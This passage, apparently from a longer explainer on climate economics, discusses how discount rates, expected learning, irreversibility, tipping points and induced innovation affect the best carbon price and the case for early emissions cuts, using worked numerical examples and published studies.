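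Economists' disagreement about the discount rate itself produces much larger differences. In the 2023 version of DICE, the social cost for 2020 is $32 at a constant rate of 5%, $87 at 3%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) uses a different model and gives a preferred estimate of $185, in 2020 dollars, at a rate of 2%. That was 3.6 times the US government's figure at the time but close to the DICE result at the same rate. In that paper, 90% of the estimates fall between $44 and $413.

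None of these newer figures comes from an act-then-learn tree. The main DICE calculation follows a single future and accounts for uncertainty through the discount rate. The rise in the price therefore reflects higher estimates of ordinary damage and lower discounting. It is not evidence against the hedging method of the 1990s, which gave a low price because its inputs were low.

In the newer results, a strict policy does somewhat worse than a moderate one, but both do much better than current policy. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that the best policy, which allows 2.6°C of warming by 2100, would make the world about $120 trillion richer in present value than current policy would. Holding warming below 2°C would bring a gain of $107 trillion, about a tenth less. Both estimates assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, so real policies would achieve less.

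The seven teams had assumed that people would know by 2020 whether damage was ordinary or extreme. In 2024, Barrage and Nordhaus still described the damage estimates as highly uncertain. They also ran DICE with other economists' estimate that 3°C of warming costs 9% of output, which raised the social cost for 2020 to $124 per ton of carbon dioxide. In the 1996 exercise, a loss of 12.5% had been the extreme case, with a one-in-twenty chance.

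## Does expecting to learn more justify waiting?

The modellers of the 1990s recommended small hedges and assumed that people would know much more by about 2020. Expecting to learn may have made the hedges smaller, but comparing act-then-learn with learn-then-act cannot test this, because the planner learns in both. A proper test compares a planner who will know the truth by the second decision with one who will know no more than at the first. The learning effect is the difference between their best first actions.

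### When learning changes nothing

Webster proved that in one large class of problems the learning effect is zero. With x₁ and x₂ again standing for emissions now and later, and C₂ for the later costs:

if ∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0, the best x₁ is the same with and without learning.

The derivative measures how much an extra unit of emissions today changes the cost of an extra unit tomorrow. The planner already counts all the later harm from today's emissions, which may be great. But if that harm is the same whatever people emit later, better information about later emissions gives the planner no reason to change today's emissions.

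Suppose people would emit 1 unit in each of two periods if emissions did no harm, and emitting x instead costs them ½(1 − x)². Emissions in either period do damage of 2.5 per unit with probability 0.2 and otherwise none, so the expected damage is 0.5 per unit. A planner who never learns whether emissions are harmful emits 0.5 in both periods. A planner who learns this between the periods also emits 0.5 in the first, then emits 1 in the second if emissions are harmless and nothing if they are harmful.

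In Nordhaus's 1991 model, damage rises in a straight line. The prospect of better science therefore doesn't affect how much we should emit today, unless early cuts change the cost of later ones.

Even when the periods interact, learning may have no effect on the best first action. If all costs are quadratic and the unknown quantity only adds a fixed amount to the cost of each later unit, certainty equivalence holds, so the best first action depends only on the average forecast.

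### Learning as a reason to emit more now

Now suppose each unit of emissions does more harm the higher total emissions are. Damage is ½θ(x₁ + x₂)², where θ is 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The cost of emitting less than 1 is the same as before.

| | Emissions now | Later, if harmless | Later, if harmful | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
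| Learning | 0.71 | 1 | −0.43 | 0.29 |
| Learning, later emissions cannot be negative | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |

Emitting slightly more now saves the planner 1 − x₁ per unit. Without learning, it also adds (1 + x₁)/2 per unit to expected later costs, so the best x₁ is 0.33, where the saving equals the added cost. With learning, the planner can cut later emissions sharply after bad news, which limits the harm from earlier emissions. The expected added cost falls to (1 + x₁)/6 per unit, and the best x₁ rises to 0.71.

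That plan relies on removing 0.43 units from the air if the gas proves harmful. If nobody can do that, the best response to bad news is to stop emitting, and the best early emissions are 0.50. Irreversibility therefore raises the best early cut from 0.29 to 0.50, while learning lowers it from 0.67 to 0.50. The claims that irreversibility calls for more caution and that learning calls for less can both be right in this example.

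Neither comparison supports doing nothing. A planner who expects to learn everything and thinks there is an 80% chance that emissions are harmless still cuts emissions by half.

### Learning as a reason to hold back

The opposite case comes from the economics of wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a choice between preserving land and developing it permanently. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

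Suppose a project is permanent once built. It yields a gain of 2 now, and later either a gain of 3 or a loss of 5, with equal probability. The later period is worth −1 on average, so building now is worth 2 − 1 = 1. Someone who will learn nothing more has no reason to build later, so waiting is worth 0, and building now is better.

If the owner will learn before the second period whether the project will pay 3 or make a loss, waiting gives up the first payment of 2 but avoids the loss. The owner then builds only if the project will pay 3, which happens half the time, so waiting is worth 1.5, more than building now.

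The prospect of learning reverses the decision here, but at other odds it would do so only if the chance of the good outcome were between 37.5% and 60%. Above that range, the owner should build now even if they expect to learn more. Below it, building now is a mistake whether or not they expect to learn. Impatience also matters, because at even odds the owner should build now if a later dollar is worth less than 80 cents today.

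Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, wrote the advantage of waiting in general form. B(0) is the later benefit of undeveloped land and B(1) that of developed land, and E is the average over what people may learn:

option value = E[max(B(0), B(1))] − max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)])

The first term is the average result of choosing after the news, and the second is the result of choosing beforehand. In the example they are 1.5 and 0. The first is never smaller, because a person who hears the news can always ignore it. Fisher also showed that this equals the value that financial economists give to a firm's option to postpone an investment. Waiting helps only if it brings information that people are free to use, so postponing a project that nobody will learn more about gains nothing.

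### Two kinds of irreversibility

Applying this to climate policy requires deciding which action is irreversible. Emitting carbon resembles developing the land, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a utility that scraps a working coal plant can't recover its money if warming proves mild, so there is also a reason to wait. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the tension between these two reasons.

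According to Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), Kolstad found in 1992 that faster learning calls for lower early emissions if the pollutant is permanent and cutting it involves no sunk costs. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning could call for either lower or higher early emissions. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) used a model of the world economy and found no significant effect from the build-up of greenhouse gas. It also suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility.

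Pindyck calculated how strong the case for waiting can be when a policy is permanent. In his first model, society can pay a one-time sunk cost to end emissions for good, and the harm per unit of pollution changes unpredictably. The best policy is to wait until that harm reaches a multiple of the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would favour acting. The multiple grows with the uncertainty. If society discounts at 4% a year and the harm has no trend but typically moves by 20% a year, the multiple is two.

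But two of that model's assumptions favour waiting. It assumes that governments cannot repeal the policy, and that damage rises linearly with the stock of pollution, so today's emissions don't make tomorrow's more harmful. A modest carbon tax that a government can later lower avoids much of the problem of being locked into a policy.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, looked for a general test of the direction. His condition depends on how the later cost of a unit emitted now changes with the planner's updated probability, π, that emissions are harmful. In the warming example, if removal is possible, that cost is:

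5π(1 + x₁)/(1 + 5π)

The cost rises steeply with π at first and then flattens. Without learning, π stays at 0.2 and the cost is (1 + x₁)/2. With learning, π goes to 0 or 1 and the average cost is (1 + x₁)/6. Better information raises the optimal level of early emissions whenever the curve flattens like this, and lowers it if the curve steepens throughout.

The test often gives no answer. When later emissions cannot be negative, the curve in the example flattens, then turns up at the point where people would like to remove gas but cannot. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. They derived their own condition and adapted an existing climate model to include learning. For most of the values they tried, the best early cuts were smaller with learning than without it.

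Like the example, that result compares two positive amounts. The Times Higher Education nevertheless reported that cutting carbon dioxide would damage the economy and that raising emissions might help. A learning effect that favours smaller cuts doesn't imply either claim.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defended the older view that the prospect of learning usually favours the more flexible choice. They pointed out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may still favour flexibility when the condition fails, and they thought the true exceptions were special cases. They measured flexibility by how much an early choice restricts later ones. This measure works well for a dam in a canyon, but in climate policy emitting and cutting emissions restrict different later choices.

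Attitudes to risk can also affect whether expecting to learn more favors waiting or acting sooner. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied goods whose use may cause damage later. They found that when the risks are small, the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only if people's motive to save against risk, which economists call prudence, is more than twice as strong as their aversion to risk itself.

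Webster explained more informally when expecting to learn should raise or lower early cuts, by comparing two regrets. People will regret having spent so much on cuts if the news is good, and having cut so little if it is bad. He argued that the second regret outweighs the first when expected damage is low but there is a small chance of severe damage, so learning then calls for larger early cuts. This isn't a reliable rule. The warming example fits his description, yet learning makes the early cut smaller, because a planner who can stop emitting after bad news risks less by emitting now.

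### Webster's test in the MIT model

Webster also tried to measure the learning effect in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Integrated Global System Model, which links an economy of twelve trading regions to a simplified atmosphere and ocean. He added Nordhaus's damage function to the model. It was too slow for the many runs he needed, so he fitted simpler equations that reproduced its results to within about 1%.

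In Webster's version, the industrialised countries make two decisions, and the rest of the world emits freely for the whole century. The first decision caps growth in the industrialised countries' emissions from 2010 to 2019 at between 0% and 1.4% a year. A cap of 0% also means meeting in full the 2010 target that Webster took from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on industrialised countries' emissions. The second decision caps growth from 2020 to 2100 at between −0.8% and 1.2% a year. The highest figure in each range means no controls.

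The planner is unsure about climate sensitivity, how fast the ocean takes up heat and carbon, and how much damage a given amount of warming does. Each has an 80% chance of a milder value (2.5°C for climate sensitivity) and a 20% chance of a more harmful one (4.5°C). In the case with learning, the planner finds out all three values before the second decision.

Learning usually changed that second decision. There was an 80% chance that the planner would allow higher emissions than without learning, and a 14% chance of lower ones. The first decision was to impose no controls, with or without learning. Webster therefore did not find a moderate hedge optimal, whereas most of the modellers in the seven-model comparison did.

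The result hardly changed when he altered his assumptions. Imposing no controls was still the best first choice even when high damage was certain, as long as high climate sensitivity and slow ocean uptake each had a probability of 20%. He also tried discount rates from 0% to 10%, a slower ocean, and a first period of forty years, and expecting to learn almost never changed the first decision. In one of the few exceptions, high climate sensitivity and slow ocean uptake each had a probability of 85%, and high damage had a probability between 95% and 97.5%. In that range, which was far from what experts believed, the planner who expected to learn made larger early cuts.

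This evidence is weaker than it appears. The best first choice was at the edge of the permitted range, so learning could not have made the early cuts smaller. The caps also came in steps of 0.2 percentage points, which could hide a small increase in the early cuts.

Webster attributed the result to weak links between the two periods. In the model, some equipment that burns fossil fuel cannot be moved to other uses, so a decade without emissions cuts makes later cuts more expensive, and a warmer ocean absorbs less carbon. But Webster estimated that these effects were small. Damage also rose almost linearly with greenhouse gas concentration over the range that near-term policy could affect. The model had no damage threshold and no way for early policy to speed up innovation. He concluded that such models could not settle whether the prospect of learning matters.

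### Adding a link through innovation

Webster next let early cuts lower the chance that later cuts would be expensive. This was a crude way of representing induced innovation, the technical progress that policy itself brings about. He could set its strength anywhere from none to complete control over that chance. With a strong link, at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the learning effect became large, and its direction depended on how likely high damage was:

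- When high damage was unlikely, the best early policy was the same with and without learning.
- At moderate probabilities, learning called for stricter early controls.
- When high damage was likely, learning called for looser ones.

In this version, early cuts are partly an investment that makes later cuts cheaper. When high damage has a moderate probability, a planner who will never learn whether it will occur may not expect to cut deeply enough to justify that investment. For a planner who will learn, the investment is worthwhile because the cheaper technology can be used if damage proves high. When high damage is already likely, a planner who will not learn expects to make deep cuts anyway. Learning then makes the early investment less valuable, because the planner may find that those cuts are unnecessary.

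These results depend on the strength of the link, which Webster assumed rather than estimated from data. He offered the exercise as an illustration, though a noticeable learning effect remained when he weakened the link. The exercise does not establish whether early policy makes later cuts cheaper, which is an empirical question.

Webster thought that people want to "wait and see" mainly because they expect mild climate damage and expensive emissions cuts, while those who want to "act now" expect the reverse. Webster therefore thought the two groups would mostly still disagree if everyone knew that no more information was coming.

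*Learning and climate change* (O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues, 2006) later reported a clear consensus among researchers on the subject that the prospect of learning does not support postponing emissions cuts. Its seventeen authors included Kolstad, Webster and Alistair Ulph, whose own model had called for smaller cuts with learning. The two findings are compatible, since a smaller cut is still a cut today, but the consensus doesn't cover how large the cut should be. O'Neill's 2008 overview of the same title opened an issue of the journal *Climatic Change* that carried several new studies of learning.

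### How people learn and whether they can respond

In one of those studies, Webster, Jakobovits and Norton used a version of DICE with uncertainty and found that the effect of learning depends strongly on whether the planner weighs the cost of cuts against damage or must meet a temperature target. The earlier example, in which 10 units of cuts may be needed, shows why a fixed target matters. With a catch-up cost of 1, a planner who will learn cuts 1.67 units now, while one who will never learn and cannot risk missing the target has to cut 5 now and 5 later.

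The same study dropped the simplifying assumption that everyone learns the truth on a set date, and modeled gradual learning from temperature records instead. Learning the climate sensitivity took longer when the ocean's heat uptake was also uncertain, because a slow rise in temperature could mean either that sensitivity was low or that the ocean was absorbing the heat. Other observations, such as sea level, could help separate the two.

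New evidence can also mislead. *Negative learning and global environmental change* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster, 2008) describes cases in which new technical information may have moved scientists' beliefs away from the right answer, including work on the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. In the paper's simulations of climate policy, such mistakes could cause large losses. A planner who waits for new evidence and trusts it completely runs this risk, which the two-period examples leave out by assuming that new evidence is always true.

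Most of this work also assumes that information arrives regardless of what people do. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher had assumed this about information on the value of preserved land. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014) instead let emissions policy produce information. The planner in their model does not know whether warming comes from greenhouse gases or from a natural trend. These explanations are hard to tell apart while emissions and temperature rise together. If the world cut emissions and warming slowed, that would be evidence that greenhouse gases were the cause.

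A sharp increase in emissions could be as informative as a cut, but people could not take the gas back if it proved to be causing the warming. Van Wijnbergen and Willems therefore argue that a sceptic who wants to find out whether emissions cause warming should favour cuts, in some cases deeper ones than someone already convinced would. They cite an estimate that natural variation would hide the answer for about 15 years. The argument requires a cut large enough to show up in the temperature record. It covers doubt about the cause of warming but leaves out doubt about climate sensitivity, which they expected people to learn little about even from a large change in emissions.

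Finally, learning helps only if governments can act on what they learn. A news report, Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), describes a later paper in which Webster argued that political systems rarely make large policy changes, and that this justifies larger cuts in the near term. In the warming example with learning and no way to remove gas, the best early emissions were 0.50, and the planner could then raise emissions to 1 or cut them to 0. If politics limits that change to at most 0.2, the best early emissions fall to 0.38, close to the 0.33 that is best for a planner who never learns.

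## How does an unknown threshold for catastrophe change the answer?

The small hedges of the 1990s came from models in which damage grows gradually with warming. In these models, a planner who has emitted too much can discover the mistake, pay for a faster cut and end up only somewhat worse off. That reasoning is much weaker if damage jumps beyond some unknown threshold of warming. The shift that follows is called a tipping point. Candidates include the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Cooling the planet afterwards would not restore either for a very long time.

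Few of the older calculations allowed for an unknown threshold. *Environmental tipping points significantly affect the cost−benefit assessment of climate policies* (Cai, Judd and colleagues, 2015) found that the risk of tipping could substantially raise the best carbon tax, even if tipping harmed only things that have no market price.

### A catastrophe somewhere in the next 100 units

Suppose the world could emit another 100 units of carbon, and one of those units will set off a catastrophe that costs 1,000. Each unit is equally likely to be the one. The first unit has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, so its expected cost is 10. If the first 30 units prove safe, the catastrophe must lie among the other 70, and the next unit has an expected cost of 1,000/70, or 14.3. In general:

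expected cost of the next unit = 1,000 / (100 − units already emitted safely)

The table compares this with two other cases. In one, damage rises smoothly as 0.1 × (units emitted)² and also reaches 1,000 after 100 units. In the other, the planner knows that the 80th unit will cause the catastrophe.

| | Cost of 1st unit | Cost of 31st unit | Cost of 80th unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth damage | 0.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 |
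| Unknown threshold, all earlier units safe | 10 | 14.3 | 47.6 |
| Threshold known to lie at 80 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The first unit adds a hundred times as much expected damage with the unknown threshold as with smooth damage, although the total at stake is the same. With the known threshold, the first unit carries no risk. But knowing the limit makes the 79 safe units scarce, since each unit emitted today leaves one fewer for later. Yohe treated his limits on warming like a fixed stock of a mineral, so his carbon price for the looser limits rose from $9 per ton of carbon in 1997 to about $235 by 2100.

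Suppose each unit of emissions is worth 12 to the people who emit it, and that the 1,000 already allows for anything they gain by emitting after the catastrophe. A planner who knows the threshold emits 79 units, while one who doesn't know it stops after 17, because the next unit would bring an expected loss of 12.05. If a unit were worth only 9, the planner who doesn't know the threshold would emit nothing.

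As a planner emits more without causing a catastrophe, the total risk left in the plan falls, but the risk from each further unit rises. A plan to emit 50 units carries a 50% risk of catastrophe at the start. After 30 safe units, the risk from the remaining 20 is 20/70, or 29%. The same pattern holds if there is an even chance that no threshold exists. The expected loss is then 5 from the first unit and 5.9 from the 31st, while the chance that a threshold lies ahead falls from 50% to 41%.

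### One tipping point in a climate model

Keller, Bolker and Bradford (2004), in *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth*, added a possible collapse of the Atlantic's heat-carrying circulation to a model of economic growth. The collapse is triggered when carbon dioxide reaches a concentration that the planner does not know. They found that large cuts in emissions may be worthwhile to avoid the collapse or merely to delay it, even if it does little damage and even if the planner expects to learn more.

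Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, built a version of Nordhaus's DICE that works much like the example, with temperature in place of units emitted. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and an upper limit, which they usually set at 4.27°C above the temperature in 1900. While the world is warming, the chance of crossing it in the next period is:

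h = (next temperature − current temperature) / (upper limit − current temperature)

Warming from 1.0°C to 1.1°C therefore carries a risk of 3.1%, and warming from 2.0°C to 2.1°C a risk of 4.4%. Economists call h the hazard rate. It enters the Bellman equation like this:

value before tipping = the maximum, over today's emissions, of [welfare now + β × ((1 − h) × V₀ + h × V₁)]

V₀ is the expected value next period if the climate has not tipped, and V₁ is the value if it has. The planner first solves for V₁, including the best policy after tipping, and then uses it to solve for V₀. The possibility of tipping adds two harms from an extra ton of emissions. The ton makes tipping more likely, and it can do more damage after the climate tips. The first effect was far larger in the simulations, mainly because a ton emitted today also raises the chance of crossing the threshold in later years.

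Lemoine and Traeger modeled two kinds of tipping point. One raised climate sensitivity from 3°C to as much as 6°C, and the other weakened the natural removal of carbon dioxide from the air by up to 75%. Without tipping, the best carbon tax in 2015 was about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. The strongest versions of the two tipping points raised it to $13.50 and $14, respectively. Peak warming under the best policy fell from 3.3°C to 2.8°C in the first case and 3.0°C in the second. They also gave the planner an added dislike of risks whose probabilities nobody can measure. With tipping points of middling strength, even an extreme dislike raised the 2015 tax by only 6%.

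Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points*, instead used a survey of climate experts to set the chance of tipping at 0.25% per year for each degree of warming since 2000. In their model, tipping gradually reduces world output by 10% over fifty years. Including this risk raised the best carbon price for 2005 from $36.70 to $55.60 per ton of carbon, or from about $10 to $15 per ton of carbon dioxide. A faster and more damaging event could more than triple the price.

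The two definitions imply different risks once warming stops. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, a temperature the world has already reached without tipping is safe forever, so policy can ease once the temperature stops rising. In Lontzek and colleagues' model, a world that stays at 2°C of warming runs a 0.5% risk every year, which adds up to 39% over a century. They point out that natural swings in the climate could set off a tipping event at a range of temperatures, which favours their version. Their extra tax therefore delays the expected date of tipping from 2214 to 2234.

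The definitions may also explain why the studies disagree about timing. In *Watch Your Step* (2014), the published version of their study, Lemoine and Traeger found that the possibility of tipping raises the carbon tax more strongly as time passes. The danger in each further degree grows as the safe range is used up, and a jump in climate sensitivity does more harm when the air already holds a lot of carbon dioxide. Lontzek and colleagues found that the extra tax due to tipping grows by about 0.8% a year, half as fast as the ordinary carbon tax. At those rates, the extra tax shrinks relative to the ordinary tax, from about half of it in 2005 to a quarter in 2100.

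Some economists had tried to imitate a tipping point by making the smooth damage curve steeper. When Lontzek and colleagues doubled or tripled the exponent in the DICE damage function, the extra tax grew faster than the ordinary one. A steeper curve therefore shifts effort to later years, unlike the random tipping event in their model, which shifts it earlier.

### Several tipping points

A single tipping point adds roughly 35% to 50% to the price in these two studies' main results. Lemoine and Traeger's draft *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (2014) combines their two earlier tipping points with a third that makes damage rise with the cube of warming instead of the square. Together, the three raised the best tax for 2015 from $5.70 to $11 per ton of carbon dioxide. The new tipping point contributed most because it harms the economy directly, while the other two harm it only through extra warming.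 The combined effect was only 5% larger than the sum of the three separate effects. The published paper, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), likewise reports that the tax nearly doubles and that peak temperature is about 1°C lower.

Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016), in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, found a much larger effect. They included five tipping points: the Atlantic circulation, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon, and a more persistent El Niño. Each eventually reduces world output by between 5% and 15%, and all five together reduce it by 38%. They used a survey of experts to estimate the odds of each event and how each would change the odds of the others. The best carbon price for 2010 rose nearly eightfold, from $15 to $116 per ton of carbon dioxide. On the best path, carbon dioxide emissions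 stop by 2050, warming levels off at about 1.4°C, and the chance of at least one tipping event by 2100 falls from 46% to 11%.

Tipping points alone do not explain this increase, because Cai and colleagues also changed the planner's preferences. In ordinary DICE, one number describes both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Cai and colleagues separated the two, citing evidence from financial markets. The price was $36 with the new preferences and no tipping points, $28 with tipping points and the old preferences, and $116 with both tipping points and the new preferences.

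Under the new preferences, the price with tipping points rises from $28 to $116, mostly because the discount rate is lower. The preferences correspond to reducing η in the discounting formula from 1.45 to about 0.67, which lowers the discount rate by about 1.6 percentage points if consumption grows by 2% a year. That change alone raises the price to $104, because losses in the distant future count for much more. Making the planner more averse to risk adds the remaining $12. Interactions between the tipping points account for only $7 of the $116.

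| Study | Tipping points | Best price without tipping, per ton of carbon dioxide | With tipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger, strongest cases | One | $10 | $13.50–14 |
| Lontzek and colleagues | One | $10 | $15 |
| Lemoine and Traeger | Three | $5.70 | $11 |
| Cai and colleagues, ordinary DICE preferences | Five | $15 | $28 |
| Cai and colleagues, new preferences | Five | $36 | $116 |

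With ordinary preferences, the studies of three and five tipping points agree that the price should roughly double. Their apparent disagreement comes largely from the old dispute about discounting. *Optimal climate policy under tipping risk and temporal risk aversion* (Fillon, Guivarch and Taconet) also found that the best policy becomes stricter when the planner dislikes risk to welfare over the whole course of time.

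The size of the losses is even less certain. Cai and colleagues called their damage figures the most debatable part of the model, and they got prices from $50 to $166 when they varied those figures and the speed of each event. A later study, *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, combined estimates for eight tipping points and tried to represent their physical workings more realistically. The Inside Climate News article *New Research Explores the Costs of Climate Tipping Points* reports that the study found an increase of 25% or more in the social cost of carbon. That supports a higher price than the smooth models gave, but a much smaller increase than eightfold.

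### When not knowing lowers the price

The right carbon price depends on how much one more ton of emissions changes the chance of catastrophe. A chance that emissions cannot affect, however large, does not raise the price. In *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, by de Zeeuw and van der Ploeg, the part of the tax that guards against catastrophe is proportional to the effect of one more ton on that chance. Their planner also saves more to build up capital that would soften the loss, which helps even when the catastrophe is unavoidable.

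Suppose an early cut costs 600 and would certainly prevent a loss of 1,000, so it is worth making. If there is an even chance that the world has already passed the threshold, the cut saves only 500 on average and is no longer worthwhile. The same is true if there is an even chance that the cut is too small to help. If the cut cost 1,200, a planner would accept the catastrophe even if they knew exactly where the threshold was.

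An unknown threshold therefore calls for more early effort than one known to be far away, but it may call for less than one known to be close but avoidable. Keller and colleagues found that uncertainty about the trigger and the resulting damage can reduce the best near-term emissions cuts in their model.

Spreading the same total probability over a wider range also lowers the price. If the catastrophe in the example could lie anywhere in the next 200 units, the first unit would cost 5 instead of 10. When Lemoine and Traeger reduced the upper limit for the threshold to 3°C, the best tax for 2015 rose to as much as $16.50. As they raised the limit towards 9°C, the tax fell back towards $10, its level without tipping. A planner who says only that disaster might happen at some temperature has a weaker case for early cuts than one with evidence that the danger is near.

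Cai and colleagues found that the carbon price usually falls once a tipping point has passed, because it is too late to prevent it. But tipping one system can make another more likely to tip. If the Greenland ice sheet starts to disintegrate, fresh water entering the North Atlantic makes a collapse of the ocean circulation more likely, so the price jumps. If the circulation then collapses, the price falls sharply. Cai and colleagues concluded that even if West Antarctica has already tipped, which they considered possible, the case for preventing the other events is hardly weaker.

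All this assumes that people notice when they cross a threshold. An ice sheet could pass the point of no return decades before anyone is sure. Tankov (2025) studies a planner who doesn't know how much carbon the world can emit before tipping and, because measurements are noisy, can't be sure whether it has already tipped. In this model, the best policy alternates between periods of strong and weak action as the perceived danger changes. This result depends on the noise and also on the assumption that the planner is reluctant to cut emissions before tipping.

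### A price that starts high and falls

In most climate models, the best carbon price rises for many decades. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, found the opposite by treating carbon dioxide in the air as a financial asset with a negative expected return. Their planner, like that of Cai and colleagues, has separate attitudes to risk and the timing of consumption, and learns about the damage over time. In their model, the best price is high today and should, on average, fall as the uncertainty resolves. An earlier version, *Applying Asset Pricing Theory to Calibrate the Price of Climate Risk* (2016), divides the price into the expected damage and a premium for risk.

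The price of emissions can fall on average once the harm is known. Suppose a ton of emissions does harm of 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise none, so the expected harm is 20. A planner who dislikes risk might pay 30 to avoid emitting it. Once the planner learns the actual harm, the price becomes either 100 or 0, with an expected value of 20. The extra 10 was for insurance against the uncertainty, which is no longer needed. However, there is still a one-in-five chance that the price more than triples, from 30 to 100.

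Van Wijnbergen, van der Ploeg and Olijslagers objected in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices* that damage grows with the economy. In the example, if the economy grows by 2% a year and people learn the truth after 25 years, the expected harm from a ton will have risen from 20 to 33, so the average price rises from 30 to 33 even though it no longer includes the insurance payment. They argued that learning only slows the rise in the price, and that even if people can capture and store carbon, the price will not start to fall for more than two centuries.

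The dispute is about whether the insurance premium shrinks faster than the economy grows. That depends on how large the premium is at the start and how quickly people learn. Learning has so far been slower than the seven teams of the 1990s assumed, and if the uncertainty lasts, most of the reason for paying the premium remains.

The possibility of severe damage also makes delay expensive. In their main case, Daniel and colleagues found that delaying a carbon price by one year costs more than 2% of annual consumption, and that the cost rises roughly with the square of the delay. In their 2016 paper on three tipping points, Lemoine and Traeger found that the possibility of tipping raises the cost of waiting until mid-century by nearly 150%. In the 2014 draft, they put the cost of that wait at $1.9 trillion if the world follows a moderate climate policy in the meantime and responds at once if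 a tipping point occurs, and at $3.9 trillion if governments respond only to the second tipping point.

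## Does acting early make later action cheaper?

The size of a hedge depends on the catch-up cost. The simplest calculations treat that cost as fixed, but early action may change it. A country that builds wind turbines may learn to build them more cheaply, while one that keeps building coal plants will have more of them to scrap. But technology may also improve while people wait. In 1996 and 1997, as governments prepared for the Kyoto negotiations, researchers argued over which of these effects was larger.

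### The case for delay and Grubb's reply

*Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations* (Wigley et al., 1996) compares different routes to the same final concentration of carbon dioxide. On the route that delays emissions cuts and ends at 550 parts per million (the 1990 level was 354), emissions rise for about forty years, from just under 7 billion tons of carbon a year to about 11 billion, and then start to fall.

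Supporters of delay gave four reasons why a late start could be cheaper. Low-carbon technology would improve in the meantime, and owners could keep existing power plants running until they wore out. Money not spent on early cuts could earn a return. Because oceans and plants slowly absorb carbon dioxide, some of the gas emitted early would be gone from the air by the time the limit mattered, so the world could emit more in total.

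Michael Grubb of the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London disputed most of this. He argued that companies do most energy research and direct it at the markets they expect. When California created a market for wind power in the 1980s, the cost of wind energy fell to about a third of its earlier level. If cutting emissions makes clean technology cheaper, waiting for the cost to fall before cutting emissions only delays that fall.

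He also argued that the point about power plants favors acting early, because choosing a clean plant is cheapest when someone is about to build a plant anyway. If the world delayed, it would spend the next few decades building at least as much new carbon-based equipment as it already had, and would then have to replace it. He added that discounting counts both for and against delay, because delay postpones the cost of cuts but also brings the damage from warming closer.

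Grubb estimated that if the world followed the delayed route to 550 ppm until 2020 and then found that it had to stay below 450 ppm, it would have to dismantle or convert more than two thirds of its carbon-based infrastructure within thirty years. That much infrastructure would exceed the whole world energy system of the mid-1990s. Grubb doubted that governments would do this, so a late start might lead to more warming instead of rapid rebuilding.

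The two camps were closer than this suggests. Richels and his co-authors had found that even the cheapest schedule included some early cuts, and Grubb opposed the large-scale use of immature, expensive technology. They disagreed mainly about where better technology comes from. In the models that supported delay, technology improved on a fixed schedule, so those models could not have shown any benefit from encouraging improvement.

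### The cost of changing direction quickly

Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, estimated how much a late change of direction would cost. They used DIAM, one of the models in the Stanford comparison. In it, the yearly cost of cutting emissions is proportional to:

x² + D² × A²

Here x is the share of emissions cut, A is how much that share rises in a year, and D measures, in years, how slowly the energy system changes. The first term is the lasting cost of using cleaner energy. The second is the cost of the transition, which quadruples if A doubles. Suppose the world has cut emissions by 20% and is adding one percentage point a year. If D is 20, both terms equal 0.04. If D is 50, the transition term is 0.25, about six times the lasting cost.

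Setting D to 20 years roughly reproduced the results of existing models, which mostly counted the replacement of power plants, cars and appliances. Ha-Duong and his co-authors thought 40 to 60 years was more realistic, because buildings and roads last longer than power plants, and new energy sources had historically taken about fifty years to grow from 1% to 50% of their eventual potential.

The table gives their results for D values of 20 and 50 and discount rates of 3% and 5%. The last row covers only a D of 50 and a rate of 3%.

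| Limit on carbon dioxide | Best cut in 2020 | Extra cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm, known from the start | 19–24% | 25–72% |
| 550 ppm, known from the start | 3–7% | 2–10% |
| 450, 550 or 650 ppm, equally likely, known from 2020 | 9–14% | – |
| 450, 550 or 650 ppm, equally likely, known from 2035 | 21% | – |

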